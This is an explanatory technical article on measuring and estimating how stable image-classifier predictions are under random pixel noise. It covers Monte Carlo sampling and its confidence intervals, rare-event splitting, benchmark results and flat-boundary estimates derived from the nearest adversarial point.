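# Testing approximate estimates of image-classifier stability against random sampling

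## What it means for a prediction to be stable under random noise

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a digit, an item of clothing or an animal. Most are now neural networks, and their labels can change when the pixels change slightly, even if a person sees no difference. Sometimes an attacker has searched for a change that alters the label, but often the change is unintended and comes from a low-quality sensor or bad light. The stability probability measures how well a classifier withstands unintended changes. It is the probability that the classifier's prediction for an image stays the same when random noise is added to the image.

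Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) call stability under random noise "average-case robustness" in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, and Zhao (2025) calls it "probabilistic robustness" in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*.

### The definition

Write an image as a list x of d numbers. The network f turns x into C numbers, one per class: f₁(x), …, f_C(x). These raw scores are the logits, and the predicted class t is the class with the largest logit. Now add a random vector ε to the image. Its d entries are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise scale. Han and colleagues define the stability probability as

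p_σ(x) = P[ argmax_i f_i(x + ε) = t ]

where P is the probability over draws of ε and "argmax" picks out the class with the largest logit. The image and the network stay fixed, and only the noise varies. The failure probability is 1 − p.

It is often handier to work with margins. The margin over a rival class i is g_i(x) = f_t(x) − f_i(x), so there are C − 1 of them, and the prediction holds while every one is positive:

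p_σ(x) = P[ g_i(x + ε) > 0 for every i ≠ t ]

(In their appendix proofs, Han and colleagues write this event with a union sign, which would require only one margin to stay positive. The proofs need the intersection, which requires all of them to.) Suppose the logits for cat, dog and frog are 5, 3 and 1. The prediction is cat, with margins of 2 over dog and 4 over frog. If a noisy copy gives 4.1, 4.3 and 0.9, the copy counts as a failure because the margin over dog has dropped to −0.2, even though the margin over frog is still 3.2. As the number of noisy copies grows, the share without a failure approaches p.

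Han and colleagues ran their experiments on four collections of small labelled images. MNIST contains grey-scale handwritten digits in ten classes, at 28 by 28 pixels. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows clothing. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle at 32 by 32 pixels, and CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in 100 classes. The input dimension d is therefore 784 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 3,072 for the CIFAR images, which have three colour values per pixel.

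The networks come in a few standard types. A convolutional network passes small filters across the image, so it responds to a local pattern wherever the pattern occurs. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network with 18 layers and shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to its output. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how much weight to give each patch when processing the others. In a linear classifier, the simplest type, every margin changes at a constant rate in any given direction.

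### Existence and frequency

A classifier is adversarially robust at x if no perturbation within a set distance of x changes the label. This notion is older and far better studied than stability under random noise. Zhao lists two related problems, which are to find the largest distance at which no such perturbation exists and to find the perturbation that raises the network's loss the most. None of the three depends on how common the failures are.

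Han and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and adversarial robustness with two images that a classifier labels correctly. The classifier mislabels 1% of the neighbourhood around image A and 99% of the neighbourhood around image B, so their stability probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Both images have an adversarial example, so a yes-or-no test of adversarial robustness gives them the same result. Someone adding random noise would almost always get B misclassified on the first attempt, but would need about a hundred attempts, on average, to get A misclassified.

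The two notions agree when the noise covers the whole neighbourhood and cannot leave it. In that case, p is below one exactly when an adversarial example exists. Logits are continuous functions of the pixels, so a perturbation that clearly fails is surrounded by a small patch of other failing perturbations, and the noise will sometimes land there. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so p is below one for practically any image and network, and only the size of p is informative.

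Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that, averaged over a dataset, adversarial robustness is never higher than the stability probability for noise confined to the same neighbourhood. The two are equal under the least favourable noise distribution, provided that a distribution may put all its weight on a single perturbation. They add that people who compute p rarely know the true noise distribution and use Gaussian or uniform noise by convention.

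A network can be stable under random noise and still fail against adversarial attacks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained networks, includes an ordinary ResNet-18 that labels 94.85% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.0% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. Under uniform noise of radius 0.03, the images it had labelled correctly stay correct with an average probability of 97.64%, and for 89.82% of them the probability is at least 0.99. At radius 0.1, the average falls to 61.65% under uniform noise and 44.2% under Gaussian noise of the same nominal radius, so the measured stability also depends on the convention used for the noise distribution.

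### How far noise moves an image

Why should a network that fails every attack survive most random noise? Much of the answer is geometry, and one can do the arithmetic by hand. Take a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.1, a tenth of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Each of the 3,072 values moves by about 0.1. The squared length of the noise is therefore about 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.7, and its length about 5.5. In general the length is close to σ√d, and in high dimensions it hardly varies: here its standard deviation is about 0.07. Practically every noisy copy lies near the surface of a sphere of radius 5.5 around the clean image. (Some formulas use a variance of σ²/d per pixel value instead, which makes σ the length of the whole noise vector.)

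The noise has a total length of 5.5 but moves the image only about 0.1 along a direction fixed in advance. The movement along that direction is the sum of 3,072 small contributions with random signs, which mostly cancel. It has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions.

A network's prediction is most vulnerable in the direction along which some margin falls fastest. An attacker puts the full length of the perturbation in that direction, while random noise in 3,072 dimensions puts only about 1/√3,072 of its length there, or roughly 1/55.

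*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) relates noise stability to the distance of the nearest error for a classifier with one flat boundary. If the boundary lies at distance D from the image, a noisy copy keeps its label with probability p = Φ(D/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable stays below z. A failure probability of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary 2.33 standard deviations away, at D = 0.23. The nearest error is then more than 20 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy, yet 99% of noisy copies keep their label. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a length of only about 0.17, which is less than the distance to the boundary. The linear example in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows a similar gap in 2,500 dimensions, where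 robustness to random noise is at least 15 times adversarial robustness.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary prediction on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks (ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs). For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies are misclassified, then used a gradient-guided attack to find a nearby error. Most images fell close to the line that a flat boundary predicts. The largest deviation was in a network trained on attacked images, where errors lay further away than predicted.

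With noise of σ = 0.08, which has a length of about 31, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of one ImageNet picture as a miniature poodle. If the boundary of that class were flat, it would be 0.246 from the original picture. An attack aimed at that class reached it at a distance of 0.189, and an attack that could end in any class found an error at 0.024.

Another result in the same paper requires no assumption about the boundary. If a fraction μ of noisy copies fail, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, that distance is again 0.23. This guarantee covers the noisy copies but not the clean image, whose distance to the nearest error depends on the shape of the boundary.

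Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, give the general theory. They prove that, to change the prediction on an input with d dimensions, a perturbation in a random direction must be longer than the shortest successful one by a factor of order √d, provided that the boundaries between pairs of classes curve little enough. Their experiments test an intermediate case, in which the attacker searches only within a random subspace of m dimensions and the predicted factor is √(d/m). When m is a hundredth of d, the predicted factor is ten. On four combinations of network and dataset, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the measured factor was on average 4% to 10% higher. This is good agreement, but they report no results for smaller values of m/d. For a single random direction, the case closest to plain noise, the constants in the theorem allow a much wider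 range of factors.

### Confidence and accuracy

Classifiers usually report a confidence along with the label, and it is tempting to read it as a measure of stability. The usual confidence is the softmax, which turns logits into numbers that sum to one. For the predicted class it can be written with the margins alone:

softmax_t(x) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{i≠t} exp(−g_i(x)))

This expression depends only on the clean image, not on σ or any other point. Take two images in a two-class problem, both with a margin of 2 and therefore a confidence of 0.88. If the margin near one image falls by at most 5 per unit of distance, the boundary is 0.4 away, which is four standard deviations at σ = 0.1, and noise changes the label about once in 30,000 draws. If the margin near the other image falls by 40 per unit, the boundary is 0.05 away and the label changes in 31% of draws. The images differ in the slope of the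 margin, which the softmax does not contain. When Han and colleagues tried the softmax as an estimator of p, it did poorly.

Stability is easy to confuse with accuracy under noise because the literature mixes the two. Accuracy compares the network's label for a noisy copy with the true label, y, while stability compares it with the network's own label for the clean image. Zhao and Han et al. both define stability as agreement between f(x′) and f(x), where x′ is a noisy copy of x. Wang et al. and the *PRBench* paper use y in the formula but describe the result as the probability that the prediction remains unchanged.

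For an image that the network labels correctly, the stability probability equals the accuracy under noise. For a mislabelled image, the two can be nearly opposite. Suppose a network labels an image of a cat as a dog, and labels 95% of the image's noisy copies as dog and 3% as cat. The stability probability is 0.95, but the accuracy under noise is 0.03. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues average only over correctly labelled images because they see no virtue in being "robustly wrong". This restriction is reasonable for a safety score but unnecessary for checking an estimator of p, since wrong predictions also have a stability probability.

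The choice affects how one reads published scores. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) report that a ResNet-18 with 90.68% accuracy on clean images of colorectal tissue scores 40.20% under motion blur. They state that they follow the *PRBench* protocol. If so, the blur score covers only the images that the network classified correctly without blur, so it would start at 100%, and the drop is larger than a comparison with 90.68% suggests.

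Han and colleagues had themselves expected p to go along with accuracy. They report that they did not find this in practice.

### Why estimate it cheaply, and why check

We can measure p by classifying many noisy copies of an image and counting the results. Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 copies per image to get a stable count, which is manageable for one image but takes a lot of computation for a whole test set at several noise scales. A formula that estimates p from only a few passes through the network would make these larger tests practical.

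An obvious use of stability estimates is to rank images. When Han and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 images by estimated stability, the least stable tended to have neutral colours and an object that looked much like its background. The most stable were bright, with strong contrast. Someone debugging a classifier could start with the least stable images. Stability can also be compared across classes. Han and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 was markedly more stable on frogs than on airplanes, and their Fashion-MNIST network was more stable on sandals than on pullovers. An average over the whole test set would hide these differences.

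A smooth formula for p also has a useful gradient, so one could train a network to raise p, though Han and colleagues leave such training to future work. A count of unchanged labels moves in steps, so a tiny change to the network's weights normally doesn't affect it, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

All of this depends on the estimate being accurate, and some of the findings were obtained with it. Han and colleagues picked their most and least stable images with the MMSE estimator, which averages margins and their slopes over noisy copies and then treats the network as linear. If that estimator is especially inaccurate on dull, low-contrast images, its errors could partly explain the pattern in the images they picked. When they compared classes, they also plotted the sampled values, and the distributions looked very similar. This supports the estimates for classes more than for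 single images, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a distribution.

An estimate built from the slope at the clean image may also be inaccurate because it uses information from only one point, while the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1 all lie about 5.5 away from the original. A linear classifier has the same slope at that distance, but a deep network may not, and the only way to find out is to classify the copies.

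## Sampling as the reference value

Classifying the copies works as follows. Record the class t that the network predicts for the clean image x. Draw n independent noise vectors ε₁, …, εₙ, add each one to x, and count how many of the copies keep the label t. Their share is the Monte Carlo estimate of the stability probability ("Monte Carlo" is the general name for calculating a quantity from random draws):

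p̂ = (1/n) Σ_j 1[ argmax_i f_i(x + ε_j) = t ]

The symbol 1[…] equals one when the bracketed statement is true and zero otherwise. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, count the failures instead, which gives 1 − p̂.

### The precision of a count

Each copy keeps the label with probability p, independently of the other copies, so the count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The estimate is right on average, and its standard error gives the typical distance between a single run and p:

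SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With the 10,000 copies that Han and colleagues used, the standard error is 0.005 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.99. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side, so one run estimates a p of 0.5 to within about 0.01 and a p of 0.99 to within about 0.002. Halving the error requires four times as many copies.

For very stable images, this precision can still leave a large relative error. If the true failure probability is 0.0001, a run of 10,000 copies will contain one failure on average, but more than a third of such runs will contain none. The standard error is 0.0001, as large as the failure probability itself. In general, the relative error of an estimated failure probability is about 1/√k, where k is the expected number of failures. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or 100 million copies if one copy in a million fails.

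### Exact intervals for small counts

The standard error depends on p, which is unknown, so in practice people substitute p̂. This works well with hundreds of failures but badly with a handful. If none of 10,000 copies fails, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the image were certain to be perfectly stable.

The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this problem because it is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. If k of n copies fail, the upper limit is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the probability at which k or more would. Statisticians call the interval exact because, for any p and n, it contains the true value in at least 95% of experiments. It is usually a little wider than necessary.

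With no failures, one can calculate the upper limit on the failure probability q by hand. All n copies keep their label with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n. For 10,000 copies without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore about 0.0003. The two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% on that side and ends at 0.00037. With five failures in 10,000, the exact interval runs from 0.00016 to 0.0012, while the standard-error formula gives 0.00006 to 0.00094, which is too low at both ends.

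Exact confidence limits matter most when a guarantee depends on the count. Randomized smoothing replaces a network's prediction for an image with a majority vote over its predictions for noisy copies of that image. If the winning class has a probability of at least p_low under the noise, no perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p_low) can change the vote. The usual procedure draws 100,000 copies per image and takes p_low from a Clopper–Pearson limit. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993, so the guaranteed radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, however stable the vote is.

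### Why image size drops out

At a given p, the standard error of the sampling estimate depends only on n, the number of copies. Papers on robustness often call sampling inefficient in high dimensions, but this is wrong if it refers to the number of copies needed. The network's label for each copy is reduced to a yes or a no, and the number of yeses follows the same binomial distribution whether the image has 784 pixel values or 150,000. Similarly, the precision of an opinion poll depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. A larger image does take longer to classify, and the same σ may produce a different p.

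The belief probably comes from related problems where dimension does matter. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, point out that even an MNIST image can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours, too many to check them all for an adversarial example. Proving that no neighbour fails requires accounting for the whole neighbourhood, but a random sample is enough to estimate the share that fail. Dimension also matters for importance sampling, which draws more copies where failures are likely and then corrects for the imbalance. Webb and colleagues rejected methods based on it because they scale poorly with dimension.

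### Matching the two measurements

Sampling gives the stability probability for whatever noise and processing the code applies. If an approximate estimator assumes slightly different noise or processing, the comparison mixes the estimator's error with the difference between the two problems. Several details of the code can cause such a mismatch.

Normalization is easy to overlook. Many networks take pixel values that have been normalized by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. Noise with σ = 0.1 added after this step has a σ of only 0.025 on the original scale from 0 to 1. The estimator's slopes must be measured on the same scale as the noise.

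Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ pushes some pixels below 0 or above 1, and many programs clip these to the nearest permitted value. Most of an MNIST image is black background, where clipping turns every negative draw into zero. This brightens the background by about 0.4σ on average and reduces the standard deviation of its noise to about 0.58σ. The clipped noise is no longer Gaussian, so either the reference should leave the pixels unclipped or the estimator should account for the clipping.

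Both methods also need the same reference label, which for stability is the network's own prediction for the clean image. This is easy to get wrong. In their November 2025 work on unknown noise distributions, Wang and colleagues divide their robustness scores by clean accuracy, and some of the results exceed 100%, which is impossible for a probability. For example, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 scores 100.09% under uniform noise. This is probably because noise pushed some misclassified images into the correct class, and these counted in the numerator but not in the denominator. Zhang and colleagues found a related inconsistency in the published code for an earlier training method, which included misclassified images in a score meant for correctly classified ones.

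The draws should be independent across images and independent of the estimator's own draws. Reusing one set of noise vectors for all images leaves each estimate right on average, but the errors then tend to have the same sign and no longer cancel in an average over the test set. It is worse for the reference to count the same noisy copies that the MMSE estimator averages over, because an unlucky draw can then shift both values together and make the agreement look better than it is.

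It is safer to choose the precision first and solve the standard-error formula for n, the number of copies, than to plot p̂ against n and stop when the curve looks flat, as is common. Neighbouring points on the curve share most of their copies, so it can look flat while the estimate is still imprecise. At p = 0.5, the estimate typically moves by only 0.0017 between 9,000 and 10,000 copies, while its standard error is still 0.005. A standard error of 0.01 requires at most 2,500 copies at any p, and one of 0.001 requires at most 250,000. The choice of precision matters because the reference's own sampling error also enters any score of the estimator's error.

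### When failures are too rare to count

At a failure probability of one in a billion, plain counting would need about 100 billion copies for a 10% error. Adaptive multilevel splitting estimates the probability of such rare events through a series of more common ones. A copy fails when its smallest margin drops to zero, and the margin must pass through every value in between to get there. The method estimates how often noise brings the margin down to a first level, then how often copies at that level reach a lower one, and so on down to zero.

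Webb and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks. (They write it with the sign of the margin reversed, so their levels rise towards zero.) One run goes like this:

1. Draw N noisy copies and compute the smallest margin of each.
2. Set the level so that the lowest tenth of the margins lie at or below it. If this would put the level below zero, set it to zero.
3. Record the share of copies at or below the level.
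4. Discard the copies above the level and duplicate randomly chosen survivors until there are N copies again.
5. Move every copy through M small random steps, undoing any step that lifts its smallest margin above the level or takes it outside the permitted noise. This spreads the duplicates apart.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

For example, if the shares are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the failure probability is 0.0004. Step 5 is a version of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a restricted distribution. As written, it suits uniform noise, which Webb and colleagues used in their experiments. For Gaussian noise, a step to a less likely position must also be accepted at random, with a probability based on the ratio of the densities at the new and current positions.

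Bounded noise may never cause a failure, in which case the levels approach zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the run when the running product falls below a chosen threshold and report an estimate of zero.

The result is unbiased if the moved copies are as good as fresh draws from the region below the level, and if the margin varies continuously. After a finite number of steps, the copies still resemble the survivors they came from, which can bias the estimate, though taking more steps reduces this problem. Webb and colleagues kept a tenth of the copies at each level because they found that keeping a larger share introduced bias, even though in theory it should reduce the variance.

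The first test of splitting against plain counting used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide, and 500 properties that the network should satisfy. Earlier work had formally proved that 172 of these properties can be violated and that the other 328 cannot. Plain counting used 10¹⁰ samples per property, while splitting used N = 10,000 and M = 1,000. Both methods gave zero for all 328 properties that cannot be violated. Plain counting also gave zero for eight of the rarest violations, whereas splitting found an example of all 172. Where violations were common enough to count reliably, the two estimates matched, and splitting varied so little over 30 runs that the error bars are barely visible in the plots.

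The image tests were closer to the problem of stability. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Webb and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, took ten test images and varied the width of the uniform noise. Where failures were common enough for plain counting, they used 5 × 10⁹ copies. On MNIST, splitting was acceptably accurate with 250 steps per level and highly accurate with 1,000. It needed more steps to do as well on CIFAR-10, so dimension affects splitting, unlike plain counting. A third test used a DenseNet with about two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100. A DenseNet is a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers. With only 300 copies per level, splitting agreed with plain counting on 5 × 10⁶ copies.

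This is good evidence down to failure probabilities of roughly one in a million, or somewhat lower for the smaller networks. Below that, plain counting cannot check the estimates. The remaining evidence is that the estimates settle as M grows and that repeated runs agree, but neither rules out an error common to all the runs. If some failures lie in a region that the copies rarely reach by small steps, every run may miss them. On the car network, splitting found every violation known to exist, which is somewhat reassuring, but the formal proofs do not give the probabilities of those violations.

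Splitting is worth using to check a fast estimator only if very small failure probabilities matter. Each level takes N × M classifications, which is ten million at the settings for the car network. If one copy in a hundred fails, simply counting the failures among 10,000 random copies takes far fewer classifications and has a relative error of about 10%.

### How many copies benchmarks use

Current benchmarks use much smaller samples. *PRBench*, released by Zhang and colleagues in November 2025, uses 100 noisy copies per test image. At p = 0.99, this gives a standard error of 0.01, ten times that of a 10,000-copy reference.

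Zhang and colleagues aim to compare networks, and 100 copies per image are enough for that. The CIFAR-10 test set contains 10,000 images, so an average over it rests on close to a million draws, and the noise draws contribute a standard error of at most about 0.05 percentage points. Values for single images are much less precise. Zhang and colleagues also report the share of images with a probability of at least 0.99, which an image reaches if at most one of its 100 copies fails. An image with a true probability of 0.98 would pass this test 40% of the time, and one with 0.995 would miss it 9% of the time. The 89.82% that they report for an ordinary ResNet-18 may therefore include some images with a true probability below 0.99 and leave out some above it. If the medical-imaging study of July 2026 by Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao also uses 100 copies, its single-image values are just as imprecise.

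The benchmark covers ten network designs, seven datasets and 13 training methods. Training a network on randomly perturbed images can make it more stable. So can adversarial training, in which an attack alters each training image to raise the network's loss. Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that adversarial training usually gives the higher stability score, although it is designed to resist attacks. The figures below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise. The adversarial training uses projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated steps along the gradient. The last two columns give clean accuracy multiplied by the stability score.

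| Training | Clean accuracy | Score, radius 0.03 | Score, radius 0.1 | Product, radius 0.03 | Product, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 61.65% | 92.6% | 58.5% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 82.32% | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 96.59% | 83.5% | 81.0% |

The scores leave out mislabelled images, so they cover a smaller and probably easier set for the adversarially trained network. The products give the share of all test images that are correct both before and after the noise. By that measure, noise training is almost ten points better at radius 0.03, and adversarial training is a few points better at radius 0.1. Adversarial training does not always have the highest score, either. On MNIST at the largest radius, 0.45, a method that trains on the worst of several random perturbations reaches 98.53%, slightly above all six kinds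 of adversarial training.

In their August 2025 paper, Mu and Lim object to threshold scores on principle, because someone must choose a tolerated failure probability. A finite sample can never settle whether an image meets that threshold, so the claim also needs a significance level, and the result is a probability about a probability. The arithmetic supports their point about samples, since even an image with no failures in 100 copies has a 95% upper limit of 3% on its failure probability. Showing that the probability is below 1% takes 299 copies without a failure.

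Their alternative, "tower robustness", uses hypothesis tests and is named after the tower law of probability. Under this law, averaging over the noise for each image and then over images gives the same result as averaging once over random pairs of image and noise. Each pair can therefore count as one trial, and an exact binomial interval applies to the average over the whole population of images. This average is suitable for deciding whether to deploy a network, but it can't serve as a reference for estimators of p, which need a separate value for each image.

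### The reference changes with the noise

In *PRBench*, the standard ResNet-18 scores much lower under Gaussian noise than under uniform noise of the same nominal radius, 0.1. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, gives 43.24%, almost the same as Gaussian noise. Most of the gap to uniform noise probably comes from the size of the noise rather than its shape. Uniform noise between −r and r has a standard deviation of 0.58r, while Gaussian noise with standard deviation r, clipped to the same range, has a standard deviation of 0.72r. By this measure, Gaussian noise of nominal radius 0.08 is as strong as uniform noise of radius 0.1, and their scores agree closely: 61.88% and 61.65% for the standard network, 82.46% and 82.32% after training with uniform noise, and 96.68% and 96.59% after adversarial training.

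When noise is independent from pixel to pixel, its effect on a smoothly varying margin is mostly a sum of thousands of small contributions. Such sums are close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of each term, so σ matters far more than the shape of the noise distribution, at least for averages over a test set.

Noise that is coordinated across pixels can be much more damaging. Wang and colleagues trained a program to find a noise distribution that makes a network fail as often as possible without changing any pixel value by more than 16/255, or about 0.063. Each noise sample is a small pattern drawn from a mixture of Gaussians and enlarged to the size of the image, so neighbouring pixels change together. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 scores 97.21% under uniform noise, 95.28% under Gaussian noise and 95.13% under Laplace noise, but 76.29% under learned noise that depends on the image and its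 label. A single learned distribution for all images lowers the score to 73.25%, so the noise doesn't have to be tailored to each image to be this damaging.

That last figure also points to a weakness in the search. Noise that can adapt to each image should lower the score at least as much as noise that cannot, and Wang and colleagues prove a result to this effect. In their experiments, however, noise that depends only on the image leaves the score at 84.17%. The search evidently does not find the worst distribution, so the learned scores are better read as upper limits on the lowest possible stability.

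The choice of noise can change which network looks more stable. The ResNet-18 scores higher than the ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same family, under Gaussian noise (95.28% to 92.42%) but lower under learned noise (76.29% to 86.84%). Part of this reversal comes from the search, which normally relies on image features taken from the network under test. When Wang and colleagues used the ResNet-18's features for both networks, the ResNet-50's lead shrank to about four points. When they used the ResNet-50's features for both, the lead almost disappeared.

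A low-compute estimator that matches sampling under independent Gaussian noise has been validated only for that noise. Even if both methods find that the network's label stays the same with probability 0.95, the label may stay the same on only three quarters of the copies when a smudge or a change in lighting alters whole groups of pixels together.

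## Estimating stability from the nearest misclassified point

The simplest estimate that Han and colleagues propose, the Taylor estimator, uses only the clean image. It takes each margin and its gradient (the direction and rate of its steepest rise) at that image and extends the margin in a straight line until it reaches zero. With one rival class, this puts a flat boundary at a distance equal to the margin divided by the length of the gradient. One can also start from the other end. Take the misclassified point closest to the image, at distance r, and treat the boundary there as flat. The formula for a flat boundary then gives the failure probability:

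1 − p ≈ Φ(−r/σ)

With r = 0.3 and σ = 0.1, the boundary is three standard deviations away, and the estimate is Φ(−3) = 0.00135.

For a linear classifier with two classes, both approaches give the same number. They differ when the margin falls to zero at a changing rate. Suppose a margin of 1 falls at first by 2 per unit of distance, then more steeply, and reaches zero at 0.3. The Taylor estimator gives a boundary distance of 0.5 and a failure probability of about three in ten million, almost 5,000 times lower than the 0.00135 obtained from the distance of 0.3. The distance r already reflects the changes in slope, so only the shape of the boundary can cause an error.

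### The first-order reliability method

Structural engineers call this calculation the first-order reliability method, or FORM. Suppose a beam's strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 4, and its load averages 35 with a standard deviation of 3, both Gaussian and independent. The beam fails when the load exceeds the strength. Strength minus load averages 15 with a standard deviation of 5, so the failure probability is again Φ(−3).

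Real structures have many uncertain quantities and a nonlinear failure condition. Engineers rescale the quantities so that each has a standard Gaussian distribution, find the failure closest to the average case (the "design point"), and replace the true boundary with a flat one through that point. The distance from the average case to the design point is the reliability index, which is r/σ for an image with independent Gaussian noise. The second-order method, SORM, also corrects for the boundary's curvature.

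One search is enough for every noise scale, because r does not depend on σ. If r = 0.3, the estimated failure probability is about one in a billion at σ = 0.05, 0.00135 at σ = 0.1 and 0.067 at σ = 0.2.

However, the distance alone is weak evidence of how often noise changes the label. If the only failures were in a tiny region at distance 0.3, noisy copies would almost never land there. If every point farther than 0.3 failed, nearly all noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1 would fail, since they lie far beyond that distance. Assuming a flat boundary gives an estimate between these extremes, and the direction of its error is known in two cases. If the failing region is convex (it has no dents or holes), it lies entirely beyond the flat boundary, so FORM cannot underestimate the failure probability. If the region that keeps the label is convex, FORM cannot overestimate that probability.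 A linear classifier with three or more classes is an example of the second case.

### Finding the point with an attack

Computing r exactly is impractical for a large network, so it has to be approximated with an adversarial attack. DeepFool is a common choice. It computes the margins and their gradients at the current point, steps to the nearest boundary predicted by a linear approximation, and repeats this until the label changes. The first step uses the same information as the Taylor estimator, and the later steps correct its error.

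Any point that an attack returns is misclassified, so the nearest misclassified point is at most that far away. If the attack misses the nearest point, r is too large, and the flat-boundary formula gives a lower failure probability than it would with the correct distance. The relative error is largest for stable images. If the attack's distance is 10% too long, the estimated failure probability falls from 0.159 to 0.136 when the boundary is one standard deviation away, from 0.00135 to 0.00048 at three standard deviations, and by a factor of 15 at five.

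A partial check can show that a failure found by an attack is not the nearest one. Where the boundary is smooth, the line from the image to the nearest failure meets it at a right angle, so the line is parallel to the margin's gradient there. If the line to the failure the attack found is not parallel to the gradient, a closer failure exists nearby. If it is parallel, a closer failure may still exist in another direction, so people usually restart attacks from several random points.

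Some networks also make attacks fail without being more stable. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences for ImageNet classifiers, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the input. Earlier work had shown that these defences make gradients vanish, so attacks that rely on gradients fail. None of the defences improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. An estimate based on the attack's distance would overstate such a network's stability.

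Even a correct r can give a misleading estimate of stability. An adversarially trained MNIST network in the same study resisted small perturbations better but did no better under noise. Ford and colleagues explain that this network violates the assumption that the boundary is flat.

### Tests on image classifiers

The main tests of the flat-boundary prediction compare distances or noise scales, not failure probabilities. This makes the prediction look more accurate than it is for estimating p. Suppose a network tolerates 20% more noise than predicted before 1.5% of copies fail. At the predicted noise scale, its failure probability is then about 0.5%, so a 20% error in noise scale corresponds to a threefold error in probability.

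Fawzi and colleagues used 1,000 images for each combination of network and dataset in their test with random subspaces of m dimensions. LeNet is a small convolutional network, and VGG-F and VGG-19 are larger ones. The table gives the ratio of measured to predicted distance when m is a hundredth of d. The last two columns are calculated for a single, perfectly flat boundary. Even with such a boundary, the ratio would not be exactly one for every image, because some random subspaces point towards the boundary more directly than others.

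| Network | Measured average | Measured standard deviation | Flat average | Flat standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.05 | 0.34 | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 1.03 | 0.14 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.04 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.04 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

On MNIST, where m is only about eight, a flat boundary explains nearly all of the spread. On ImageNet it explains much less, so individual images differ from the prediction more than the averages suggest. Some of this difference may be due to the attack, which had to find the nearest misclassified point both within the subspace and overall.

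Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, tested fully random noise. For each image, they searched for the amount of noise at which the classifier gives 1.5% of noisy copies a different label, and compared it with the amount predicted from the distance to the nearest misclassified point. The types of noise ranged from one that puts most of the change into a few pixels to one that changes every pixel independently and uniformly.

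Their prediction contains one constant, which they fitted to be 0.72 using 1,000 MNIST images and a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They kept this value for VGG-19 and 200 ImageNet photographs, and the predicted curve stayed close to the measured one for every kind of noise. Reusing the constant makes this a fairer test than refitting it, although they show the agreement as plotted curves and not as an error for each image.

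It is a little surprising that one constant works, because the exact value depends on the type of noise. For a flat boundary facing a random direction, it would be about 0.65 for noise drawn uniformly from a ball and 1.13 for independent uniform noise on each pixel. Real networks depend more on some pixels than on others, which lowers the second value and probably explains why 0.72 was adequate.

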